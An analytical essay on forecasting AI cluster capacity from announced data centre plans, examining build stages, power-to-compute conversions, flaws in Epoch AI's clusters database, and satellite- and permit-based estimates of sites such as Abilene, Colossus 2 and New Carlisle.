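# Forecasting AI cluster size from announced plans, and how often the plans are delivered

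## From announcement to a working cluster

An AI cluster is a large number of AI chips on one campus, joined by a network fast enough that they can work as one system. Companies use clusters to train AI models and to run them for customers. The biggest ones now need as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will take about as much power as Seattle uses, some $32 billion of buildings and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and around two years of building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

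Companies and governments announce large AI clusters years before the clusters are running, giving a location, a capacity and an opening date. Anyone forecasting AI developers' computing power must then decide how much of each announcement to believe. Knowing the steps between an announcement and a working cluster, and how much money and permission each one takes, helps with that decision.

### The steps

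Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, point out that announcing a project through a press release, a real-estate filing or a letter of intent doesn't meaningfully bind anyone. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data centre forecasts, so they have a commercial interest in making rival forecasts look careless. One of their examples is APR Energy. In June 2025 it announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for someone to develop the site and someone to use it.

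Next the developer needs control of land, through a purchase, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement. Large operators hold sites in many places without building on all of them, so securing land is a weak commitment. Securing power is a much stronger one. ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and cooling engineers, tells planners to treat power as the first criterion in choosing a site, and warns that waiting for a grid connection may take longer than construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the wait has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A developer can instead generate power on site, as at Abilene, which starts on natural gas and connects to the grid later. However, gas turbines also have long waits, of up to seven years according to Quartz (2026).

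Local and state authorities issue permits for zoning, building, water and air quality. Almost every data centre needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. Neighbours can also object at a public hearing during this stage.

The developer then needs financing and a tenant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking and $12 billion on land, buildings and utility works. A developer with land, power and permits but no tenant therefore has no obvious source for about two thirds of the money. Once financing is in place, the developer orders the equipment with long waiting times. Large power transformers take 128 weeks on average, according to Quartz, so a developer that orders them after breaking ground has probably missed its date. Suppliers want deposits, so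 at this stage the developer is risking a substantial sum on the project. For on-site generation, buyers commonly prepay 10 to 15% to hold a place in the queue.

The physical work comes last. Crews clear the land, build the shell, install cooling and electrical equipment, connect the power, install the chips and run the first workloads. The shell is often the quick part. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior fit-out, racks and networking, and assumes a longer gap if it sees no cooling or power equipment. The order can change. In 2025 Meta installed chips in weatherproof fabric structures before the permanent walls were ready, as SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) describes.

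Commercial trackers divide this sequence into stages. *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions* (Scollard) lists the ten that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie uses, from "disclosed" through zoning, land, permits and local approval to construction and operation. Eight of them come before anyone breaks ground. None records a signed power contract, a tenant or an equipment order, so two projects at the same stage can differ greatly in readiness. Knuhtsen and colleagues use a cruder test that fits the costs better. They treat a project as past its riskiest period once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits, and they also look for equipment orders. This is a working rule from people who watch many sites, and they give no success rate for it.

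### What "1 GW" can mean

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses and the rest of the site. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the big cloud companies) and 1.4 for others. Estimating the number of chips from IT power also requires an allowance for everything else in the server room. For systems built on Nvidia's GB200, Epoch AI estimates that the servers need 1.53 times the power of their AI chips, and that all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers.

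Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. A cluster's size in H100-equivalents is the total peak 8-bit performance of its chips divided by that of one Nvidia H100, which is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Suppose a developer announces "a 1 GW campus". Assume that its peak PUE is 1.4 and that each chip draws 1.2 kW and matches 2.5 H100s. The chip figures are round numbers for Nvidia's GB200 generation.

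| What the gigawatt refers to | IT power | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW | 478,000 | 1.19 million |
| Facility power | 714 MW | 341,000 | 0.85 million |
| Facility power of the finished campus, with only a 200 MW first phase open | 143 MW | 68,000 | 0.17 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of seven, and a press release could describe any of the rows in the same words. Electricity use gives another figure because average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. The 99 sites in Epoch's database total 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a gap large enough on its own to make a comparison between two trackers misleading if they use different measures.

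The conversion from power to computing also changes over time, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power record. Together, these rates imply that each megawatt at the largest sites holds roughly 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier. Converting a forecast in megawatts to H100-equivalents therefore requires an opening date. A campus that opens a year late may have more computing than its original plan implied, if its owner fills it with current chips.

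### Phases

The last row of the table reflects the fact that companies open large campuses in phases, each with its own capacity and date. The headline figures in an announcement are usually the size of the finished campus and the date of the first phase.

An announcement may give a project's full size alongside a date that applies only to its first phase, and anyone who pairs the two will record large delays on projects that might be on schedule. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced 1.2 GW in February 2025, with 50 MW to be live by the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that had the whole 1.2 GW arriving in 2026, 24 times what the company had said. Energy Abundance planned 5 GW for its Data City, with 300 MW in 2026. Epoch AI's cluster data include a plan for a 1.5 GW campus at Neom in Saudi Arabia, with a first phase of 300 MW in 2028.

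The remedy is to forecast each phase separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) did this for Microsoft's Fairwater campus, forecasting a first phase in March 2026 and full operation in September 2027. Even then, the dates for later phases are less certain than those for earlier ones. Epoch AI now projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will be completed in the second quarter of 2028, with about 2,263 MW of IT power.

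### Why published build times disagree

Estimates of how long it takes to get a cluster working range from four months to more than eight years. Most of the disagreement arises because the estimates use different start and end points.

The short figure in common use is 12 to 18 months, which Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects, gives as the typical construction time. The longer figures, from BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), also include the years of preparation before construction.

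| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Start of construction | Data centre comes online | 12–18 months |
| Epoch AI | Visible land clearing or construction | Facility power reaches 1 GW | 1–3.6 years |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Land purchase | Delivery of the data centre | Can exceed 4 years |
| BloombergNEF, hyperscalers | Start of preconstruction | End of construction | 5.3 years |
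| BloombergNEF, other developers | Start of preconstruction | End of construction | 8.4 years |

Sightline's outlook covers 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. They average about 245 MW each, so its figure should be shorter than Epoch's, which measures the time until a site reaches a full gigawatt. BloombergNEF's totals look out of line because they include a preconstruction phase of three years for hyperscalers and 5.7 years for everyone else. Subtracting that phase leaves 2.3 and 2.7 years of construction respectively, well within Epoch's range. Nearly all of the hyperscalers' time advantage therefore comes before construction starts.

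When Epoch published its range in November 2025, no AI data centre had yet reached a gigawatt, so every interval ended on a projected date. The shortest, one year, was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second campus in the Memphis area. Because the range was partly a summary of plans, it is a poor test of whether plans are realistic. Epoch also said more broadly that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but that covers only the time to first operation, which can come long before a site reaches a gigawatt.

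xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the first Colossus, a famous outlier, took 122 days to build, when others had told the company to expect 24 months. But xAI fitted out an existing warehouse, so the 122 days don't include clearing land or building the shell. The figure is good evidence of how fast a determined company can install cooling, power and chips, but weak evidence of how long it takes to build on an empty site.

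Companies also define completion differently. Epoch AI notes that some call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when a computing cluster first comes online. Build times measured from the start of construction leave out projects that never break ground. This limitation applies to the finding by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, that the median build had become five months faster across 138 projects due in 2025.

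How long a forecaster should allow for a cluster's first phase depends on how far the plan has come. One to two years is reasonable for a site with cleared land, power and equipment on order. If a company has issued a press release but has no land, the forecaster should allow four years or more, whatever date the release gives. Even the shorter estimate rules out many announced dates. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported on capacity that was due that year but showed no sign of construction. With a 12-month build, that capacity would arrive in 2027.

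### Two forecasts, and four ways to miss

One use of a list of plans is to forecast the size of the largest single cluster on a given date, which affects how big a training run one developer could do in one place. Epoch AI's record series rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when Colossus 1 led, to 300,000 in June 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier analysis, found that the performance of the leading system doubled every nine months, compared with every seven in the newer series. These records are only a proxy for the largest cluster, because several customers may share a campus and outsiders often can't tell who uses which part.

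The other kind of forecast is of total capacity across all sites on a given date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch's total for January 2026, which is based on chip sales. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW in the United States by 2030, counting data centres of every kind. That is 52% higher than its December 2025 forecast, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW, so the forecast depends on announced plans.

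Delays affect forecasts of the largest cluster and of total capacity differently. The largest cluster depends on a handful of campuses, and with a doubling time of seven months, a half-year delay at the leading site can leave it almost a full doubling short of the forecast. One site's delay barely changes the total, but a shared cause, such as a transformer shortage, can reduce it by holding up many sites at once. The total can also be checked against chip sales, since the chips that companies buy must end up somewhere. BloombergNEF's scenario based on chip sales implies 63 GW more US capacity by 2033 than the firm expects to be built.

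A planned cluster can be late, smaller than announced, moved or cancelled. Core Scientific was to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues saw in satellite images that several buildings on its campus in Denton, Texas, still had no chillers in late October. The developer Crusoe cut its plan for Goodnight, also in Texas, from seven buildings to as few as three or four, so the project could open on time and still deliver about half of what a forecaster had counted.

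Relocated projects are hard to spot because developers often withdraw a proposal before a formal vote and file it again in a friendlier county. Developers also announce several projects in parallel to find out which can get permits and power first, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026). Adding up these projects overstates how much will be built, because the developer never meant to build them all.

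A project is cancelled when its developer gives it up or an authority refuses it for good. Scollard separates "cancelled", "withdrawn" and "denied", which is useful because a developer that withdraws from one site may build at another. In December 2025, after months of opposition, developers in Michigan withdrew a rezoning application for a $1 billion data centre that a local official linked to Meta. Latitude Media calls this a cancellation, which is correct for that township. But if the same company builds the same halls two counties away, a tracker that follows sites will show one cancellation and one new project, even though the total planned capacity has been delayed, not reduced.

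## Databases built from announcements

Epoch AI's GPU clusters database is a public list of existing and planned AI clusters, compiled mostly from their owners' announcements. It began as the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which measured how fast operating clusters were growing. The researchers recorded planned clusters but excluded them from that analysis. Forecasters want those excluded entries, but Epoch didn't design the database to track what becomes of each plan.

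### Where the entries come from

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* used Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. The researchers took the top 10 to 30 results for each phrase and also searched country by country. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters on each page. More than 20,000 websites yielded about 2,500 possible clusters, which the researchers checked by hand.

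Epoch added clusters from existing lists. One was the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. It usually lists the number of processor cores, which Epoch divided by the cores per chip to get the number of AI chips. Epoch also used MLCommons benchmark results, the chip rental marketplace gpulist.ai, and its own database of AI models. These lists mostly cover machines that already run, so the planned entries rely heavily on announcements and press coverage.

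Searches like these probably find new plans more easily than cancellations. Companies want coverage when they announce a cluster, but they can drop one without saying so.

Epoch AI includes a planned cluster in its database if it expects the cluster to pass the size threshold when it opens. For clusters after 2024 the threshold is 1,000 H100-equivalents, so entries range from modest national projects to campuses of several gigawatts. Epoch withholds names and rounds figures in its Chinese entries to protect its sources, so outsiders can't check whether a particular Chinese plan was carried out.

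### What an entry records

Epoch AI defines the fields that matter most for planned clusters as follows.

| Field | What Epoch enters | In a planned entry |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Existing (over 80% of chips available), Planned or Decommissioned | Planned |
| Certainty | How likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described | The same question about the future |
| Single cluster? | Yes, No or Unclear: one campus with a fast network | Often Unclear |
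| Possible duplicate | True if there is more than a 20% chance that another entry covers the same cluster | The same |
| Builds upon | A link to the previous phase | The same |
| Superseded by | A link to the next phase, once that phase is operational | Normally blank |
| First operational date | First confirmed date on which at least 80% of the cluster could run a workload | Normally blank; the expected date goes in a free-text note |

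The "Certainty" field is the closest thing to a forecast in Epoch AI's database. In a copy of the table from about June 2025, each large cluster has one of three labels: Confirmed, Likely or Unlikely. Epoch's field definitions don't give a probability for any of them.

The labels are hard to convert into probabilities because each covers very different projects. Project Ceiba, a cluster that Amazon planned with Nvidia, is labeled "Confirmed" because Nvidia officially reported the plans, which shows only that the plans existed. "Likely" covers both the first phase at Abilene, which was already under construction, and five European "AI gigafactories" that had no sites because the EU was still asking for proposals. Epoch also labels an Oracle cluster of 131,072 chips "Likely" while noting "Uncertain if this will actually be built".

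The Certainty label also combines doubt about whether a project will be built with doubt about its details. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), staff lower an entry's Certainty when they have to estimate details such as the type of chip. A project that is almost sure to open with unknown chips can therefore get the same label as a well-specified project that may never be built. A forecaster can reasonably use "Unlikely" to set aside rumours, such as the one about a $200 billion Meta campus, but it would be a mistake to give every "Likely" entry the same chance of delivery.

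Operational dates in the database tend to be late, which makes measured delays too long. Epoch enters the first date on which it has confirmation that a cluster was running, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says most of these dates are probably a few weeks to a few months late. The table gives 18 February 2025 for the second phase of Colossus, although some evidence indicates that it was running by 4 December 2024. Comparing that entry with a planned date could overstate the delay by up to 11 weeks.

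### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had 825 entries as of March 2025. The researchers cut it to 470 in five steps.

| Entries removed | Number | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Below the size threshold or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicates | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty below "Likely" | 15 | 583 |
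| Planned | 113 | 470 |

The subtraction works only if each step counts entries that survived the earlier steps. The 113 are therefore the planned clusters that had already passed the other four tests. The full list of plans was probably longer, since it would also have included possible duplicates, rumours, and projects that might span several campuses.

The single-cluster test is especially severe on large plans, because an early announcement rarely describes the site's layout or network. In the June 2025 copy of Epoch AI's table, only one of the seven largest planned entries passes both that test and the Certainty test. It is the third phase at Abilene. The test removes Meta's campus in Louisiana and the planned campuses in Abu Dhabi, South Korea and Neom. This is sensible when studying clusters that exist, but it would ruin a forecast of the largest cluster. (The paper's own figures for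 this field don't quite agree: elsewhere it counts 28 entries marked "No" or "Unclear", fewer than the 36 it removed.)

The duplicate test can also exclude entries that are probably separate clusters. The paper flags an entry if the chance of duplication is above 25%, and the later documentation lowers that to 20%, so counts made under the two rules aren't strictly comparable. If all 92 flagged entries had been only just above 25%, about 69 of them would have been separate clusters.

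The true number was surely lower, since some of the duplicates are obvious. One entry comes from a research paper on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on a cluster the database already lists. But Epoch estimates in a note that a cluster used by the start-up Inflection AI has about a 50% chance of being part of a larger Nvidia and CoreWeave cluster in Texas. A forecaster adding up capacity should count half of the Inflection cluster. The database stores only a yes or no for duplicates, so the probability is recorded only if someone wrote it in a note.

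### Counting the same capacity twice

Removing duplicates is difficult because announcements overlap in several ways. In the simplest case, one project appears under two names. SemiAnalysis alluded to a cluster of 100,000 chips in the Middle East, and Epoch AI thinks it is probably the cluster that Microsoft was to operate for G42, an Emirati AI company. A later announcement may also expand an earlier plan. Foxconn announced a cluster of 4,608 chips in Taiwan and later one of 10,000. Epoch couldn't tell whether the second included the first, so Foxconn's plans total either 10,000 chips or 14,608.

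Adding up the entries for a cluster's phases causes larger errors. Epoch AI creates a new entry whenever an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips, and that entry normally gives the size of the whole cluster after the upgrade. Applied Digital's campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, was to open in buildings of 100, 150 and 150 MW, so the database lists its phases as 100, 250 and 400 MW. Adding these gives 750 MW for a 400 MW campus. In Abu Dhabi, the entries for the two phases of Stargate UAE and for the 5 GW campus around them add up to 6.2 GW.

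Users can avoid this error by following the links between phases and keeping only the latest phase due by the forecast date. Epoch fills in "Superseded by" only once the later phase is running, so for planned phases users have to follow "Builds upon" instead.

Sometimes an announcement gives one figure for several sites. Microsoft said it would put more than 20,000 chips in three Swedish towns without giving the split, and Epoch entered a third of them at each. The total is still about right, but the largest of the three clusters may be larger than its entry shows. The paper reports a similar problem in China, where some computing zones publish a single total for several campuses.

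Chip counts can be vague even for one site. Cloud companies advertise clusters of "up to" some number of chips, which may be the most a customer could order. Epoch AI lists an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200 chips as existing but notes that Oracle may never have built one that size. In Japan, the telecoms company KDDI expected "1,000 units" of an Nvidia system that comes in racks of 72 chips. Epoch recorded 2,000 chips for this cluster, but it would have 72,000 if a unit is a rack.

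When the chips are unknown, Epoch estimates computing capacity from power. For clusters several years away, it also assumes that computing per watt will improve by a factor of 1.26 a year, which doubles it in three years. Epoch therefore gives the planned Neom campus, at 1.5 GW in 2031, the same 5.1 million H100-equivalents as a 3 GW campus planned in South Korea for 2028. Epoch calls the 2031 date a "very rough guess". A forecaster would do better to start from the announced megawatts and show how they are converted to computing capacity.

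Plans also change without any clear announcement. Amazon and Nvidia first described Project Ceiba as 16,384 chips of one generation and later as 20,736 of the next. Epoch kept both versions and labeled the first "Unlikely", so a user who ignores the labels counts 37,120 chips for one project. Inflection AI said in June 2023 that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s. After an upheaval at the company, Epoch couldn't establish whether anyone had finished it. Two years later, the entry was still labeled "Planned" and "Likely".

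### What is missing

These problems inflate the list, but the capacity missing from it is a larger error. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the dataset covered 10 to 20% of the world's operating AI cluster capacity in early 2025. The researchers based this range on comparisons of their chip counts with public estimates of chip production and of what individual companies owned.

The dataset's coverage was uneven. It had 20 to 37% of the H100s ever made, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself. It had 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. Companies that rent out clusters have a reason to advertise them, but Google and other large companies that use their own chips internally have much less reason to, and may publicise only their biggest sites.

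Multiplying the database's total by five or ten would therefore give a poor estimate of world capacity. It would give a worse estimate of planned capacity, because the coverage estimate applies to operating clusters and the share of planned capacity in the database is unknown. The planned entries contained another 920,000 H100s, against 830,000 H100s and H200s in the operating ones. The apparent doubling may only reflect companies publicising future clusters more than running ones.

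The gap also means that a delivery rate from this database would cover only projects whose owners chose to announce them. Many of those owners are start-ups seeking customers or governments seeking investors, and they might deliver less often than a company that builds for itself without announcing it. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with the database because unannounced projects aren't in it.

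### Why there is no delivery rate

Calculating a delivery rate requires a list of plans with their original dates and a record of what happened to each one. The database doesn't reliably include either. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search service, when each cluster was first announced and when it was due, but the table has no column for the announcement date or the original due date.

A planned cluster's due date appears in a free-text note, such as "Planned Q2 2025", "Planned 2030" or just "Planned". For operating clusters, the same note usually gives the actual opening date, so updating an entry after a project opens is likely to erase the promised date. Without an older copy of the entry, readers can't tell whether the project opened on time or a year late.

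The recorded date can also change before a project opens. The cloud company TensorWave aimed to have 20,000 AMD chips running at two sites by the end of 2024. In the June 2025 copy, Epoch AI lists both sites as due in the first half of 2025. The copy still includes the original target only because Epoch quoted the sentence containing it as evidence for the chip count. Scoring TensorWave against the later date would hide a delay of up to six months.

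An overdue entry doesn't by itself show that a project is late, because the cluster may have opened without anyone updating the entry. In the same copy, a 5,000-chip cluster in Singapore due in the second half of 2024 was still listed as Planned, and so was a 36,000-chip cluster from the cloud company Together AI due in the first quarter of 2025. Together AI had said only that its cluster would be available "starting" that quarter, so it could have kept its promise with far less than the 80% of chips that Epoch requires. Some entries are also inconsistent. For example, a cluster that the start-up Magic rents from Google has the status Existing but the date "Planned".

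Epoch doesn't report what became of the 113 planned clusters in its paper, documentation or dataset page. The file Epoch recommends downloading doesn't help, because it omits everything left out of the original analysis, including the plans. The raw file includes them, but Epoch advises against using it.

The database is also out of date. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) give 6 September 2025 as the date of the last update to *GPU Clusters*, and at that time aimed to add major clusters within a month of their announcement. By April 2026, Epoch AI had marked the dataset as deprecated and was directing readers to its separate database of large data centres, which uses satellite images and permits. The documentation still describes a file "refreshed daily", which readers could easily mistake for a sign that someone is still adding clusters.

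A forecaster needs another source for current plans. But old copies of the database have become more useful for checking whether plans were delivered, because they record what companies were promising in mid-2025, and many of the promised dates have now passed. Someone could take the planned entries from an old copy, merge the duplicates and phases, trace each date to the company's own statement, and discard the dates that Epoch guessed. They would then need independent evidence of what is running at each site.

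If all 113 projects were already due and their outcomes were independent, a delivery rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. In practice the margin would be wider, because some of the clusters aren't due until 2030 or later and several share an owner.

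## Satellite images and permits

Most independent evidence of what is running at a site comes from satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images and permits to estimate how much capacity each campus has and when its next building will open. It publishes the estimates in its data centres database, which has replaced its clusters database. The database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. A year later it covered 99 sites. Each entry is a dated log of construction that gives the reasoning for each step, so readers can tell whether a date is based on a company's statement, an image or a rule of thumb.

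Epoch AI's database groups buildings into one "data centre" if they share an owner or operator and lie within roughly 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them. Meta's Prometheus, which is scattered across a business park in Ohio, counts as one data centre. Since a data centre in the database isn't always a cluster, the largest entry may overstate the size of the largest cluster.

### Finding a site and reading its permits

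Most searches begin with the same kinds of announcements and news stories used for the older database, so they can miss a project that nobody has mentioned. But images sometimes show sites that Epoch wasn't looking for. While searching for parts of Prometheus, its staff found Amazon and Microsoft campuses nearby. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, staff scanned images of Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

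From above, a data centre looks a lot like a warehouse. Epoch AI identifies data centres by the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These clues work less well in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the substation may be indoors.

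Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days when skies are clear, and are sharp enough to date land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and Epoch has few of them. By July 2026, it had five high-resolution images of OpenAI's Abilene campus and three of Microsoft's campus near Atlanta.

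Satellite images can't show buildings that haven't been started, so for those Epoch relies on permits, especially air permits, which list the number and size of the backup generators. Developers often install enough generators to run the whole site, so adding up their capacity gives an estimate of peak power. This method is becoming less reliable at the largest AI campuses, where backup capacity can be much lower than peak power. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. An air permit filed in May 2026 suggests that New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, will gain 14 buildings and reach 2.3 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Some local governments don't put permits online, and a permit records only what the developer planned when it applied.

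### Which plans get in

Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and its analysis gives the project "a significant chance of being completed". It puts no number on "significant". The construction requirement is the more important of the two, because it excludes projects that have only a press release and an option on land. It also limits most of the coverage to the next two or three years, about as long as a big campus takes to build, so the data is of little use for forecasting 2030.

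A delivery rate calculated from this database would therefore apply only to projects that had already broken ground. It should be much higher than the rate for all announcements, but still below 100%, because plans can change after construction begins. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI decided to pull out of an expansion at Abilene.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. It compared the total across its sites with an estimate of all AI chips sold. The older clusters database had covered 10 to 20%. Based on the new interval, the world total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. The estimate covers only capacity that is already running, and the share of future capacity in the database is unknown.

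Much of the missing capacity may be in sites below 100 MW, which are easy to overlook. Overlooking them causes far more error in a forecast of total capacity than in a forecast of the largest cluster, because a gigawatt campus is hard to hide.

### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so the amount of heat a building can remove limits the number of chips it can run. Epoch's cooling model starts from the type of cooling unit and features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is arithmetic:

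- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, and lies between 1 and the peak PUE. The server and IT overheads account for other computing equipment, and are 1.53 and 1.14 for GB200 systems. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

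Epoch illustrates the first step with Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska. Staff counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts three gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. That flow is equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, so the model's estimate was within 1% of the permit-based figure.

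However, this match is on cooling capacity, and a forecaster needs IT power. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 implies at least 175 MW of IT power for the building, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives only 79 MW per building. Spare towers, or towers running below their rating, might explain some of the gap. Counting the towers alone would overstate the site's power by more than a factor of two.

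Abilene is a better place to follow the later steps, because several sources describe the same buildings. The developer, Crusoe, reported 103 MW of IT power for each of the eight buildings. If each chip again draws 1.2 kW, it needs 2.09 kW of IT power with the GB200 overheads, so one building can run about 49,000 chips. At the same 2.5 H100s per chip, that is 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 H100-equivalents for the first building, based on about 50,000 chips.

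Facility power at Abilene is less certain. Epoch's six estimates, some from direct reports and others from its models, range from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW for the whole campus. Epoch settled on 147 MW per building. The choice of estimate also affects when the campus passes a gigawatt, which takes six buildings at 190 MW each but seven at 147 MW.

### How wrong the estimates can be

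Epoch AI calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it could only compare the model's results with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned the model using the same reference data. The largest error was bigger before the tuning.

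Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the database lists a site at 500 MW, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 357 and 700 MW. The power record has been doubling every ten months, so a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. Specification data suggest that cooling capacity alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch hasn't seen an error that large in practice.

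xAI's Colossus 2 provides a good check, because its owner later published figures. In September 2025 Epoch counted 121 chillers there, enough for about 200 MW. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, from a firm that sells its own satellite-based model, had counted 119 about two weeks earlier. A filing for SpaceX's share sale then gave the first cluster 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the servers alone and multiplies by 1.14, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The chillers had suggested 84% of that.

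Estimates this accurate are good enough to reject a wild claim. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported from satellite images that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Musk's figure was almost three times too high, which is more than a 40% error in the estimate could explain.

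The model's estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW. Epoch now puts the IT power of the campus's first building at 369 MW. Staff noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was far too high for a building of that size. They might not have noticed a smaller error, such as an estimate of 300 MW instead of 200 MW.

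Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment to count. New Carlisle, the second-largest site in the database by power, is one of the campuses built this way, so its estimates rest on permits, building counts and chip data. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings that Epoch already believed were open.

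Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists argues that images can support broad estimates of capacity, though its report's author worked on Epoch's database and so isn't neutral. Heim and Pilz seem right about chip types, which Epoch has to infer from purchases. Epoch has estimated power better than their argument would suggest, at least where it had a second source to correct the first.

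### Dating a building

An image of a finished building doesn't show whether it is operating, so analysts look for indirect signs, such as cars parked neatly at the entrances in place of construction vehicles. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* relied partly on the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in some images. The best evidence so far comes from Prometheus, where a drone filmed one group of six buildings in infrared on 31 August 2026, and the roof vents of four were hot. The adjacent gas plant was running 69% of its turbine capacity, about what four of the six buildings would need, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*.

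Without such evidence, Epoch AI assumes by default that a building takes 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, which looks optimistic. At New Carlisle, Building 11 had a roof on 10 May 2025, and Epoch counted it as operational 227 days later, on 23 December. Building 4 at Abilene took at least 239 days, and the first two buildings at Omaha took about six and eight months. Some of these buildings may have started operating before Epoch counted them, so the true gaps could be shorter. A forecaster who sees only a new roof should allow seven or eight months.

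For a building further from completion, Epoch finds an older one that once looked the same and assumes that the new one will take as long to finish from that point. In March 2026, Building 8 at Abilene looked roughly like Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch expected Building 3 to open in April, seven months after the September image, so it forecast that Building 8 would open at the start of November. It later changed the date for Building 3 to 23 May but didn't update the one for Building 8, which by the same reasoning would now be mid-November.

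New Carlisle has a similar problem. Epoch dates the last 14 buildings to March 2028 by adding 22 months to May 2026, when several foundations were supposedly visible. But the same entry describes the land on 3 June as bare, with no foundations. If that is right, the 22 months should be counted from a later date, and March 2028 is too early.

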